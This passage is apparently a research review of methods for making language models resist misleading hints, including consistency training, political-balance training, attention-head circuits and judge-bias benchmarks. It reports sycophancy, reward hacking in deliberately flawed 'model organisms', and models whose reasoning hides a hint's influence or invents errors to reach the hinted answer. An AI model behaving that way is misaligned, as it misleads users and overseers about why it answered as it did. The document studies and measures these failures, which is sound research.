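Wang, Zhao and colleagues made the bonus and penalty larger for wrong hints because they consider resisting a wrong hint more important than accepting a right one. This biases the model slightly against hints. If the model thinks the suggested option is correct with probability $p$, choosing it earns $p-0.5(1-p)$ on average, and choosing the other earns $-0.3p+1.5(1-p)$. The two are equal at $p\approx0.61$, so a model that is 55% sure of the suggested option should still pick the other one.

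### Results with one trained hint type

Under wrong majority hints, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% and robustness from 63.6% to 80.0%. Three repeat runs with different random seeds averaged 78.2% robustness, so the gain is stable. Accuracy on plain questions also rose, from 77.0% to 84.4%. Larger models without the training did worse under the same hints, at 72.5% for Qwen3-8B and 75.2% for Qwen3-14B.

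A model that ignored hints completely would be equally accurate with right and wrong ones. The difference between the two is therefore a useful check:

| Hint | Original: right / wrong hint | Difference | Trained: right / wrong hint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (used in training) | 83.8% / 70.1% | 13.7 | 91.9% / 83.3% | 8.6 |
| Authority (held out) | 82.5% / 73.1% | 9.4 | 87.9% / 75.6% | 12.3 |
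| Distraction (held out) | 78.8% / 45.9% | 32.9 | 77.5% / 85.0% | −7.5 |

The trained model still leaned towards the majority, though less than before. With authority hints, such as a claim that experts recommend an option, it became more accurate whether the hint favoured the right or the wrong option, but the gap between the two cases grew. Much of that improvement seems to come from answering the questions better, not from relying less on the hints. With distractions, which are irrelevant personal details such as a liking for Italian food, the trained model overcorrected and did better when the detail favoured the wrong option than when it favoured the right one.

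The most striking result is the rise in accuracy from 45.9% to 85.0% under wrong distractions, but the 45.9% figure may be a mistake. Wang, Zhao and colleagues report practically the same four distraction results for the original model on their validation questions, which come from different subjects, and such a close match is very unlikely. On two other question sets, MedQA and HellaSwag, accuracy under wrong distractions rose by only 1.5 and 4.0 points, although the original model had less room to improve there.

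The training didn't help with the order of the options. When the correct option came second, robustness fell from 38.6% to 36.4%. This is probably a drop of one question, from 17 to 16 out of 44, because the other results for this condition before and after training also fit a total of 44. The model's preference for the first option is much clearer. After training, it was right 90.4% of the time when the correct option came first and 40.9% when it came second.

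Other models also improved, but some remained easy to mislead. Under wrong majority hints, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B, an open model from Meta, rose from 25.4% to 38.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

### Comparison with other training methods

Supervised fine-tuning on examples of correct reasoning under majority hints gave mixed results. The accuracy of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B on plain questions fell from 84.3% to 52.1%. Qwen3-4B, however, reached 80.5% accuracy under both wrong majority hints and wrong distractions, close to the 83.3% and 85.0% of the new method. This weakens the claim by Wang, Zhao and colleagues that supervised fine-tuning fails to generalize, although the gap in robustness under wrong majority hints was larger, with 68.8% for fine-tuning and 80.0% for the new method.

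They also read 50 samples of reasoning from each version of the model. The supervised model wrote that it was independent of other people's opinions in 89% of its samples but checked the answer by calculation or logic in only 12%. In one sample, it wrote that popular opinion would not influence its judgment, then gave the wrong answer to a chemistry problem without calculating anything. The original model checked the answer in 45% of its samples, and Epistemic Independence Training raised that to 91%.

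All but one of the supervised model's published samples open with the same sentence, so the model may have learned from formulaic demonstrations, and better demonstrations might have given better results. Wang, Zhao and colleagues propose that imitation teaches the wording of independent reasoning but not the reasoning itself, though they treat this explanation as only suggestive.

Simpler and older alternatives also did worse than the new method under wrong majority hints. An instruction to resist social influence lowered accuracy from 70.1% to 64.9%. Group DRO reached a robustness of 74.0%, and invariant risk minimization, which trains a predictor to work equally well with and without hints, reached 76.2%. On wrong authority hints, invariant risk minimization did slightly better than the new method, at 74.7% against 72.9%.

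### Which parts of the training matter

When Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained only on wrong hints, robustness to wrong majority hints rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, higher than with balanced hints. But robustness to correct majority hints fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, whereas with balanced training it fell only to 89.7%. Testing with wrong hints alone would have wrongly ranked training on only wrong hints above balanced training.

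Balanced hints were not enough by themselves. Without the bonus and penalties tied to the hint, robustness to wrong hints was only 65.8%, and training on accuracy alone left the model about where it started. Following the hint brings no advantage in such data, for the reason given in the argument from prediction, but this seems to have been too weak a signal to change an existing tendency within a short training run. Most of the improvement came from the explicit penalty.

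Because the penalty favours distrust, Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested whether the model still accepted genuine authority. When authoritative statements supported the correct answer, its accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.3% after training, while its accuracy on the same questions without the statements stayed at about 77%. They take this as evidence that the model verifies such claims. But the statements were always right, so a model that had come to trust authority more would improve too. The larger difference between right and wrong authority hints in the main test fits that explanation.

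Wang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that one test can't rule out excessive scepticism. All their experiments use multiple-choice questions, four types of bias and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their hints come from templates, while hints in real conversations may be subtler and more varied. Only the added hint is balanced, so the model may still use other shortcuts in the questions.

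They also point out that majority hints and distractions both come after the options, whereas authority hints appear inside an option. The stronger transfer to distractions may therefore be due to this shared position rather than a general resistance to irrelevant text.

### Consistency between political sides

In all these experiments, the researchers can remove the hint and see how the model answers without it. Questions that elicit political bias often have no such neutral version, because the topic itself is the cue. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of charges when asked to attack Christianity. Given the same request about Islam, it declined a blanket attack and offered a more qualified critique. A reader has to compare the two responses to see the bias clearly.

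Phan and colleagues test models on 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, with identical requests for each side. They measure sentiment consistency, which is high when the two responses use similar rhetoric, and what they call helpfulness consistency, which is the average helpfulness of all responses. The second name is misleading because a model that fully helps one side and refuses the other gets the same score as one that half-helps both.

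A model could score well on the first measure by hedging about everything, and on the second by arguing for whatever the user wants. The training therefore rewards both balance and helpfulness. For each topic in the balance part, Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a left-leaning and a right-leaning response in advance. It then judges where the trained model's response falls between the two, and a response at the midpoint gets the highest reward. Phan and colleagues multiply this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but empty response gets no reward. On a separate set of prompts, the training rewards only helpfulness.

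With about 1,000 training prompts, Qwen3-14B's sentiment score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of the seven leading models in the comparison, none of which had been trained on this scoring scheme. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, which guards against a model that has merely learned to score well with Gemini, but both judges used the same list of manipulation techniques. A separate public test with different prompts provides stronger evidence: the share of paired requests that the model treated even-handedly rose from 82% to 98%.

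The topics come from American and Western politics, and each test consists of a single request, so the tests would miss a bias that builds up over a conversation. The training also depends on how extreme the two prepared responses are. If the left-leaning one is milder than the right-leaning one, the midpoint lies to the right of centre, and the model learns to treat that slant as balanced. Phan and colleagues audited the prepared responses for this problem but have not yet tried responses written and labelled by people.

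## What the trained models have learned

A model that follows fewer wrong hints after training may have become better at judging hints, or it may just give them less weight. To find out which, Gupta and colleagues tested correct hints as well as wrong ones and moved hints to new places in the prompt. They trained models on the same data with four consistency methods and wrote down their predictions before each experiment, but only 14 of the 27 they scored were correct.

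The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and they answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter and no reasoning. A user's suggestion came before each of the 1,213 training questions, and it was correct in 239 of them. The four methods were bias-augmented training, activation matching, rate matching and attention matching. Attention matching trains the model's attention heads, which control how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones, to spread their attention over the question in the same way with and without the suggestion.

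In one question, the user asks for the product of −8 and −4 and adds "I believe the best solution is B, any disagreements?" Option B is 4, so the hint is wrong. Harmful cue following is the share of questions, among those the model answers correctly without a hint, on which a wrong hint like this makes it switch to the suggested option. Helpful cue following is the share of questions, among those the model gets wrong without a hint, on which a correct hint leads it to the correct answer.

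### Transfer to other kinds of hint

The table shows harmful cue following for the trained hint and the average for five held-out kinds:

| Training | Gemma, trained hint | Gemma, held-out | Llama, trained hint | Llama, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 42.1% |
| Bias-augmented training | 11.6% | 42.1% | 35.0% | 42.1% |
| Activation matching | 24.1% | 47.9% | 23.6% | 32.6% |
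| Attention matching | 25.7% | 48.6% | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Rate matching | 9.1% | 28.2% | 4.2% | 18.8% |

Every method worked on the trained hint but had a weaker effect on held-out hints. Bias-augmented training left Llama's average unchanged because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The model became less likely to defend a wrong answer inserted as its own (75.1% to 58.0%) but much more likely to accept an argument for a wrong option (50.9% to 74.3%).

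Rate matching transferred best, although part of its advantage on Gemma is an artefact. After this training, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that contained no hint, and a model that keeps answering D will seem to resist any hint that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this, rate matching reduced the influence of held-out hints on Gemma about as much as bias-augmented training did, but it remained clearly better on Llama.

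Some of the improvement on Gemma had little to do with hints. Fine-tuning the model on its own answers to questions without hints lowered harmful cue following from 49.0% to 23.7%, a reduction about two thirds as large as the one from bias-augmented training. On Llama, the same control raised harmful cue following to 59.2%.

### Correct hints lose their influence too

Gupta and colleagues compared the two kinds of hint by dividing the drop in helpful cue following by the drop in harmful cue following. For example, activation matching on Gemma lowered helpful cue following by 30.9 points and harmful cue following by 25.2, a ratio of 1.23. They would have called a method selective at a ratio of 0.5 or less. The ratios were between 1.10 and 1.32 for the four methods on Gemma and between 1.24 and 1.36 for three of the four on Llama.

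The exception was bias-augmented training on Llama, with a ratio of 3.55. It lowered harmful cue following when hints came before the answer options but raised it when they came after. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so the ratio's denominator was a net drop of only 4.1 points.

A ratio above 1 does not show that correct hints lost more influence than wrong ones. The untrained models followed correct hints more often, so that rate had more room to drop, and the two rates come from different questions. A second comparison uses the same questions for both rates. It takes questions that the model gets wrong without a hint and suggests either the correct option or another wrong one. With activation matching, the share of correct hints that Gemma followed fell from 66% to 9%, and the share of wrong hints fell from 58% to 4%. Across all methods and both models, the drop for correct hints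 minus the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 points. Gupta and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, but it is the clearest evidence that the training did not make the models better at telling correct hints from wrong ones.

They argue that this follows from the training objectives, because ignoring the cue minimizes all of them. If a model picks option B in 30% of its answers without a hint, consistency training pushes the rate with the hint back towards 30%, whether or not B is correct. Even when the hint was right, the target in bias-augmented training differed from the hint on 144 of the 239 questions for Gemma and 114 for Llama, so the models learned to reject those correct hints.

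Whether this counts as a failure depends on how informative the hints are. Gupta and colleagues define a cue as text that gives no valid evidence for an answer, and their training hints were right about 20% of the time, about as often as random suggestions would be. Debiasing is supposed to make a model ignore such hints. The loss matters in ordinary use, where a user who suggests an answer often knows something, because a model trained this way would give that suggestion less weight too.

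Using the correct answers during training did not teach Gemma to follow only the helpful cues. In one variant, Gupta and colleagues kept the model's own answer as the target when it was right, replaced a wrong answer with the hinted one when the hint was right, and dropped the remaining questions. Helpful cue following then fell by 24.3 points instead of 38.4, but harmful cue following also fell by less, 22.9 points instead of 30.4, so the variant mostly weakened the training. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a model needs some other way to recognize correct hints in order to accept only those, and a 2-billion-parameter model answering in one letter may not have one.

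### When the hint moves

Gupta and colleagues placed each hint at four positions: before the question, just before the answer options, just after them, and at the end of the prompt. The table gives the share of harmful cue following that each method removed, with Gemma first and Llama second. A negative number means wrong hints gained influence.

| Training | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
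|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-augmented training | 95.1% / 72.0% | 88.5% / 45.5% | 40.3% / −15.2% | 18.0% / −20.7% |
| Activation matching | 92.0% / 92.5% | 79.1% / 69.8% | 12.7% / 9.5% | 9.3% / 7.1% |
| Attention matching | 91.2% / 92.0% | 78.4% / 66.5% | 6.4% / 7.4% | 2.5% / 5.4% |
| Rate matching | 92.4% / 97.3% | 91.8% / 92.3% | 54.2% / 74.7% | 38.2% / 61.5% |

Rate matching on Llama depended least on position. On Gemma, the preference for D again inflates rate matching's figures for the position after the options, and a stricter count lowers them to 18% and 10%.

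Late hints are also stronger before training. The untrained Gemma followed 87.8% of wrong hints at the end of the prompt, compared with 49.3% of those before the question. But strength doesn't explain the pattern. Among hints that the untrained Llama followed about equally often, activation matching removed 82% of the influence when the hint came before the options and 17% when it came after them. New wordings made little difference for hints before the options, so the effect of training seems to depend more on where the hint appears than on how the user phrases it.

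A likely reason is that these models process text from left to right. A hint before the question can change how the model represents the whole question, and training can undo that change. A hint after the question cannot affect that representation, so it must influence the answer in some other way.

Chua and colleagues varied the position of the cue in their original training data, which should reduce the problem. When Gupta and colleagues did the same, bias-augmented training reduced harmful following of cues at the end of the prompt by 93.2% on Gemma and 55.4% on Llama. But on Llama, the reduction for cues before the question fell from 72.0% to 38.3%, and the training did not become selective on either model.

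### The heads that carry the hint

Another way to find out what training has changed is to examine the parts of the model that carry a hint's influence. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked for these parts by patching attention heads. They ran the model on a prompt with a wrong hint, but replaced a head's output at the last position, just before the answer, with its output from the same prompt without the hint. If the model then returned to the correct answer, that head had helped carry the hint's influence.

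In three models, patching a selected set of eight attention heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, pooled over four kinds of hint. Patching random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. Some of the selected heads, called readers, mostly attend to the letter given in the hint. Others, called writers, have a large effect on the answer but usually attend elsewhere.

The models still used this circuit after consistency training. Patching it corrected 60% to 91% of the trained models' remaining hint-induced errors, compared with 82% for the original Gemma and 65% for the original Llama. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%. Most of the remaining errors involved held-out hints, which the training had never targeted, so it isn't surprising that those hints still act through the same heads. But patching also corrected 72% to 97% of the errors caused by the trained hint, although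 there were only 5 to 73 such errors per method.

Gupta and colleagues also copied groups of attention layers from a trained model into the original one. For activation matching and attention matching, copying either of the two groups before the circuit reproduced about half to three quarters of the improvement, while copying the layers after the circuit reproduced at most 8%. These methods therefore seem to reduce what reaches the circuit. Gemma's early reader heads attended about a fifth less to the hint on prompts where the training had worked, but their attention barely changed on prompts where the model still followed the hint. This is only a correlation. Over all prompts with the trained hint, attention to it fell by 11% to 14%, much less than the 30% Gupta and colleagues had predicted.

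Training against one kind of hint may not protect against the others, even if they act through shared heads. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's average activations when it followed each kind of hint and when it didn't. The difference is a direction in the space of activations, and subtracting it corrected 7% to 20% of the hint-induced errors. Different hints had different directions, and on Llama the directions for a user's suggestion and for an inserted earlier answer were partly opposed. Hints may reach the same heads by different routes, which would help explain the weak transfer, though nobody has tested this directly.

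The two papers also seem to disagree about where the bias comes from. The paper on directions attributes it largely to the tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, because four of five pretrained models switched answers no more than 4% as often as their tuned versions. *Many Biases, One Circuit* reports that the heads exist before that tuning. Pretrained models often follow hints in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answer correctly, so there are few correct answers for a hint to change. This probably explains much of the disagreement, because the paper on directions gave each pretrained model and its tuned version the same prompts and counted only correct answers that a hint had changed.

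Later stages of training can still make the problem worse. The influence of hints grew in 12 of 13 comparisons between one checkpoint and the final reinforcement learning stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. Rewarding correct answers is evidently not enough to reduce reliance on hints, which fits what Wang, Zhao and colleagues saw when they trained on accuracy alone.

### Whether balanced rewards give a different result

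Wang, Zhao and colleagues claim that Epistemic Independence Training, which balances right and wrong hints and rewards correct answers, makes models generally independent of hints. They define independence as giving the same answer whatever the hint. A perfectly independent model would therefore ignore correct hints too, so their claim is closer to the findings of Gupta and colleagues than it first appears.

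Their results can still show whether the model became selective. With right majority hints, Qwen3-4B scored 6.8 points higher than on plain questions before training and 7.5 points higher afterwards. With wrong ones, it scored 6.9 points lower before training and only 1.1 points lower afterwards. A model that had learned to tell right hints from wrong ones would show this pattern. With authority hints, which were absent from training, the gain from right hints instead shrank from 5.5 to 3.5 points, and the loss from wrong ones grew from 3.9 to 8.8. The test was small, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but this apparent ability did not carry over to a new kind of hint.

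The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which part of the training matters. Qwen3-4B chose between two options after writing out its reasoning, so it could check a suggestion before accepting it. Gemma and Llama chose among more options without reasoning. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning with known answers, whereas the consistency methods took their targets from the model itself. Gupta and colleagues say the balanced method may keep correct hints effective, but they did not include it in their comparison. They also cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna on two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. After training much like bias-augmented training, these models agreed less often with users who were right, so the ability to reason does not prevent this loss.

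### Models that are already sycophantic

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what consistency training does to models that already behave badly. Africa and Mani built 108 "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a particular flaw, and applied seven methods that train a model on its own outputs or activations. To produce sycophancy, they used examples in which a user always proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. The resulting models also confirmed wrong proposals.

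Activation matching raised the rate of sycophancy by 18.8 percentage points on average and reduced it in only 2 of 20 runs. Bias-augmented training raised it by 10.0 points, but this increase could be due to chance, since the rate fell in 7 of 20 runs. The same two methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, by 55.2 and 48.5 points respectively.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already uniform and weakens behaviour that varies. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of confirmation and praise, while the reward hacks differed widely. Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result for sycophancy, which Africa and Mani explain by noting that the models in that study usually answered plain prompts without sycophancy, while the model organisms' answers often contained it. This is a little puzzling,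 because their example of a plain prompt just asks for the divisor and gives the model no opinion to agree with, though perhaps the model organisms gave praise out of habit anyway.

One planted flaw was an ordinary textual shortcut. In the training data, restaurant reviews that mentioned "ambiance" tended to have fairly high ratings, and the test data reversed this link. Across all methods, consistency training reduced reliance on the shortcut in half the runs and increased it in the other half.

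Consistency training may be less risky for models already tuned to follow instructions. It increased sycophancy by 19.8 points on average in pretrained Llama models but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. All of these flaws were artificial, and language models did much of the scoring. Africa and Mani recommend reducing sycophancy by other means first and testing the model again after consistency training.

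### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Imran and colleagues tested how far bias-augmented training conceals a hint's influence. They took the questions where adding a hint had switched the model's answer to the suggested option, and measured the share of responses containing anything that would make no sense without the hint. This share fell substantially for both the trained hint and the held-out hints. It stayed close to its original level after similar training without hints, so the drop came from matching responses across prompts with and without the hint.

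Rate matching did not significantly lower the share for any held-out hint, but it did lower the share for the trained hint on gpt-oss-20b. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward therefore does not guarantee that the model will keep mentioning the hint. Rate matching was also less effective than bias-augmented training at stopping either model from following the trained hint. No model got more than about a quarter of the test questions right, so some of the switched answers were probably guesses that changed by chance.

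Gupta and colleagues repeated part of this experiment with the original training program and got a smaller effect. The share of answers that switched to the option suggested by the trained hint fell from 65.0% to 36.2%, compared with a fall to about 14% in the original logs. They could not determine the cause, but it may be the short training run or differences between the two computing set-ups.

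Models can hide a hint's influence without any consistency training. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models questions with a suggestion from the user or from an authority such as a Stanford professor. The models answered either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. On questions that Qwen 2.5 7B had answered correctly without a hint, it followed an authority's wrong suggestion 83.9% of the time when answering directly and 20.7% of the time after reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, as its rate rose from 16.0% to 25.1% with reasoning.

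When a model did give the suggested answer after reasoning, its text often contained a calculation error, an invented fact or a contradiction that led to that answer. On questions of opinion, it tended to leave out arguments for the other side. Responses had about the same length, sentence structure and tone with or without a hint in the prompt, so a reader would have to check the argument itself to notice the problem. Even then, the reader could not be sure that the hint had caused a particular mistake.

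Feng and colleagues also estimated which answer three of the models favoured at successive points in their reasoning. The models' preference for the hinted answer could grow or shrink along the way, and when it shrank, they rarely wrote that they were correcting for the hint. The comparison of the four consistency methods used single-letter answers, which don't allow such changes, so its results may not hold for models that reason first.

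## Judges trained on answers with injected biases

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench to measure how often a cue overturns a judge's correct verdicts. They start from pairs of answers that people have ranked. For seven cues of style, such as length, citations and confident wording, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers so that the cue is stronger in the worse one and weaker in the better one. Two other cues leave the answers unchanged. One is a statement that most people prefer the worse answer, and the other is the phrase "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" between the answers, which makes the second look like a correction of the first. The researchers test for position bias by moving the better answer from first place to second, and for gender and race bias by opening the better answer with a line such as "I am a woman". They keep only the altered pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro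 ranks the same way people ranked the originals. The finished test has 4,504 pairs.

Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right without the cue. With the cue, 20 of those 80 verdicts become wrong, and 5 of the other 20 become right. The Bias Sensitivity Rate is 20/80, or 25%. Accuracy falls by only 15 points, from 80% to 65%, because it also counts the five new correct verdicts.

Since the rate leaves out those five, it can exaggerate a bias when verdicts move in both directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 10.2%, with 384 correct verdicts becoming wrong, but 291 wrong ones became right, so its accuracy fell by just 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate of 35.2%, with 1,087 correct verdicts becoming wrong and 118 wrong ones becoming right, a much clearer pull towards the cue. Some of the corrections may be due to better judging. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), which studies judges that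 can gather evidence before deciding, found that a cue sometimes led the judge to make a decisive check it had skipped.

A judge can be accurate on the original pairs and still be sensitive to injected biases. Two judges built on Llama 3.1 8B were both right on about 83% of the original pairs, but one had a sensitivity of 23.3% and the other 11.4%. Models fine-tuned to write verdicts were often more sensitive than general-purpose ones, with rates as high as 42.4%, so ordinary preference data may teach some of the bias.

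### Attractive answers with errors in them

GPT-4 had written most of the preferred answers in existing preference data, so a judge could learn to favour GPT-4's long, detailed style. In 2024, *OffsetBias* tried to correct this by adding counterexamples to the training data.

The researchers first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but struggled to get difficult enough ones. Asking for particular errors worked better. In one method, GPT-4 writes a question that resembles the original but requires a different answer. A weaker model answers the original question and GPT-4 answers the altered one, so GPT-4's answer is polished but off topic. In the other method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answers the original question with a deliberate flaw. The example in the instructions is a convincing description of the kookaburra as a bird native to Korea.

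They then discarded every example that both GPT-3.5 and a judge trained on ordinary data got right. This makes the method adversarial in the stricter sense, because it keeps only examples that at least one of these models got wrong. The remaining 8,504 examples made up about 3% of the final training data.

Training on answers with injected biases raised the accuracy of a judge built on Llama 3 8B to 85.0%, from 66.3% with ordinary data. The test used 80 handwritten pairs, each shown in both orders. The largest gain came on requests that refer to a missing text, such as a request for a summary with nothing to summarize. The judge should prefer an answer that asks for the text over one that invents it, and its accuracy on these pairs rose from 34.6% to 92.3%. It still often preferred answers that followed an instruction inside the input text instead of the user's own, and its accuracy there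 rose only from 29.2% to 50.0%.

Some of the improvement depends on how closely the training examples resemble the test. Leaving the off-topic examples out of training lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar, a test in which the worse answer often looks better. The researchers had created those examples by adapting a method that LLMBar's designers used to build part of the test.

Training a reward model on the same data raised its accuracy on the handwritten pairs from 71.3% to 77.5%, but lowered its accuracy on the pairs about familiar knowledge from 91.7% to 58.3%. The drop was from 22 correct to 14, in only 24 trials.

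Most of the flawed answers came from GPT-4, so the judge may have learned to distrust GPT-4's style instead of learning to notice errors. *OffsetBias* mentions this possibility and warns that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction. It therefore recommends using the data only alongside other preference data.

### Training against named cues

Zhou and colleagues returned to the approach that *OffsetBias* had found difficult, building each wrong answer around a particular cue. GPT-4o both wrote and checked these training answers, and its check removed 11.9% of them. Two people examined a sample and found attractive formatting and flattery in all 28 answers meant to contain them, but concrete detail in only 10 of the 14 meant to contain it.

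Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with Qwen3-235B, a model from another company, because GPT-4o might be too lenient towards its own writing. The two models agreed in 83.7% of cases, which Zhou and colleagues take as reassuring. But this is weak evidence, because two checkers that each discarded 11.9% of the answers at random would agree 79% of the time.

The judges are of two types. The first writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. It is trained to imitate reasoning from GPT-4o, then trained further by reinforcement learning, with one reward for naming the better answer and another for using the required format. The training data contain one answer pair with an injected cue for every four ordinary pairs.

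The second type gives each answer a score, as a reward model does. Its contrastive loss compares the better answer with an ordinary worse answer and one containing a cue, all at once. In its standard form, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\frac{e^{s_b}}{e^{s_b}+e^{s_w}+e^{s_c}}$$

where $s_b$ is the score of the better answer, $s_w$ that of the ordinary worse answer and $s_c$ that of the worse answer with the cue. If the scores are 2, 0 and 2, the loss is 0.76. Lowering $s_c$ to 0 would reduce it to 0.24. Training pushes each worse answer's score down in proportion to its share of the denominator, which is 47% for the answer with the cue and 6% for the ordinary one. The loss therefore concentrates on whichever worse answer the judge currently rates too highly.

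The table compares training on the new data with ordinary training and with *OffsetBias*. JudgeBench is a separate test that uses difficult pairs of answers, one of which is clearly correct.

| Judge | Training data | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Bias Sensitivity Rate | Agreement on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | Ordinary | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 53.4% |
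| | *OffsetBias* | 74.8% | 66.9% | 20.5% | 51.4% |
| | Injected cues | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Ordinary | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 60.9% |
| | *OffsetBias* | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 61.4% |
| | Injected cues | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | Ordinary | 79.8% | 60.0% | 31.2% | 60.6% |
| | *OffsetBias* | 78.4% | 63.5% | 27.7% | 60.0% |
| | Injected cues | 77.2% | 83.7% | 9.3% | 56.6% |

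The written and scoring judges are not directly comparable. A scoring judge sees one answer at a time, so the tests of position, majority opinion and apparent second thoughts don't apply to it.

For the scoring judges, most of the improvement comes from the new training data. With Qwen2.5-7B, adding examples with injected cues while keeping the ordinary pairwise loss lowered sensitivity from 33.3% to 14.4%. The contrastive loss without the new data lowered it only to 30.4%, and using both lowered it to 12.2%.

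A larger share of biased pairs did not help the written judge. With equal numbers of biased and ordinary pairs, sensitivity was 11.9%, and agreement on RMB, another general test, fell from 60.7% to 53.2%. Sensitivity was higher (15.1%) with two biased pairs for every four ordinary ones. A peak in the middle has no obvious explanation, so results may vary by several points between training runs.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the training preserves general judging ability, which is mostly true. Both scoring judges improved on RM-Bench, a test that includes subtle errors and differences in style. But agreement on JudgeBench was slightly lower than with ordinary training in all three comparisons, by 3.7, 2.6 and 4.0 points.

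### Whether the judge ignores the cue or punishes it

The training and test examples use the same list of cues, although different models wrote them. Training on the *OffsetBias* data, which follow no such list, lowered sensitivity by only 0.2 to 3.7 points. This is the closest comparison here to a held-out test, and it suggests that most of the gain comes from training on the types of cue that appear in the test.

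Zhou and colleagues did not leave any type of cue out of training to test it afterwards, and they give only overall results for the trained judges. Gender and race make up 624 of the 3,004 test pairs for scoring judges, so with an overall sensitivity of 9.3%, the rate on those two combined could be as high as 45%. The existing scoring judges in the study had rates between 18% and 55% on race, so a high rate after training would not be surprising.

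The judges may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of the worse answer. After the new training, all three are more accurate with the cue than without it, and ignoring the cue would not explain so large an improvement. The Llama judge is right on 77.2% of pairs without the cue. Adding the cue overturns 9.3% of these correct verdicts, which leaves 70.0% of all pairs. To reach its 83.7% accuracy with the cue, the judge must also correct about 60% of the verdicts it got wrong without the cue. With ordinary training, the equivalent share is about 25%.

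A judge could easily learn to penalize the cue itself, because the cue is always in the losing answer in the constructed pairs. Wang, Zhao and colleagues similarly found that a model trained only on wrong hints also resisted right ones. The ordinary pairs probably include good answers with citations or careful formatting, which should limit the effect, but Zhou and colleagues did not balance the cues between better and worse answers.

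The 60% may also have causes other than a flaw in the judge. The test included only rewritten pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged correctly, but the original pairs were not filtered this way, so the rewritten pairs may be easier. An invented citation or a false figure also makes an answer worse, so a good judge should penalize it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had none of this training, corrected 40% of its wrong verdicts once the cue was present. The comparison is rough because that figure covers all twelve cues and a different type of judge, but it suggests that penalizing the cue explains only part of the 60%.

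JudgeBiasBench always puts the stylistic cues on the worse answer, as does Yin and colleagues' citation test. A clearer test would put them on the better answer.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) examines this risk in judges strictly instructed not to reward citations. The instructions worked on pairs with equivalent content, and commercial judges still handled at least 93% of clear errors correctly. But a judge that has learned to discount anything resembling a citation may miss the difference when both answers reach the right conclusion and one supports it more completely. Training on injected cues could have the same effect, and the Bias Sensitivity Rate would not reveal it.

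### Correcting a judge without training it

Yin and colleagues found that judges can correct many of their own biased verdicts. In their method, self-debiasing, a judge reviews its first verdict for a named bias and then decides again. This improved results in 20 of 21 combinations of three models and seven biases. For example, Gemma's accuracy on pairs with a long wrong answer rose from 76.4% to 91.6%.

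Reviewing the verdict worked less well against fake citations. It corrected 28 of the 106 verdicts that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong, while a warning before the first verdict corrected 62. In its reviews, Claude typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still called the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

Yin and colleagues also asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias" without naming one, and describe this as nearly as effective as naming the bias. That is true for position and emotional tone, but not for long wrong answers, where accuracy rose from 94.0% to only 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named the bias. A developer who doesn't know which cue to look for would therefore lose some of the benefit, as they would with training data.

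The study also includes a small test of how well training transfers, using a separate model that other researchers had trained to detect four types of bias and advise the judge. On three new types, this detector made results worse in five of nine cases, which Yin and colleagues see as a failure to generalize. But no drop exceeded 2.6 points, and with fake citations the detector improved all three judges, by 2.4 to 10.8 points. The average change across all nine cases was slightly positive. The detector's worst result was on a bias it had been trained to detect. Gemma gave the same verdict whichever answer came first 83.7% of the time without the detector and 60.4% with it.

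These results can't show whether prompting works better than retraining, because Yin and colleagues tested stronger judges on different pairs and did not retrain any of the judges. Their tests of confidence and formatting have the same one-sided design as their citation test.

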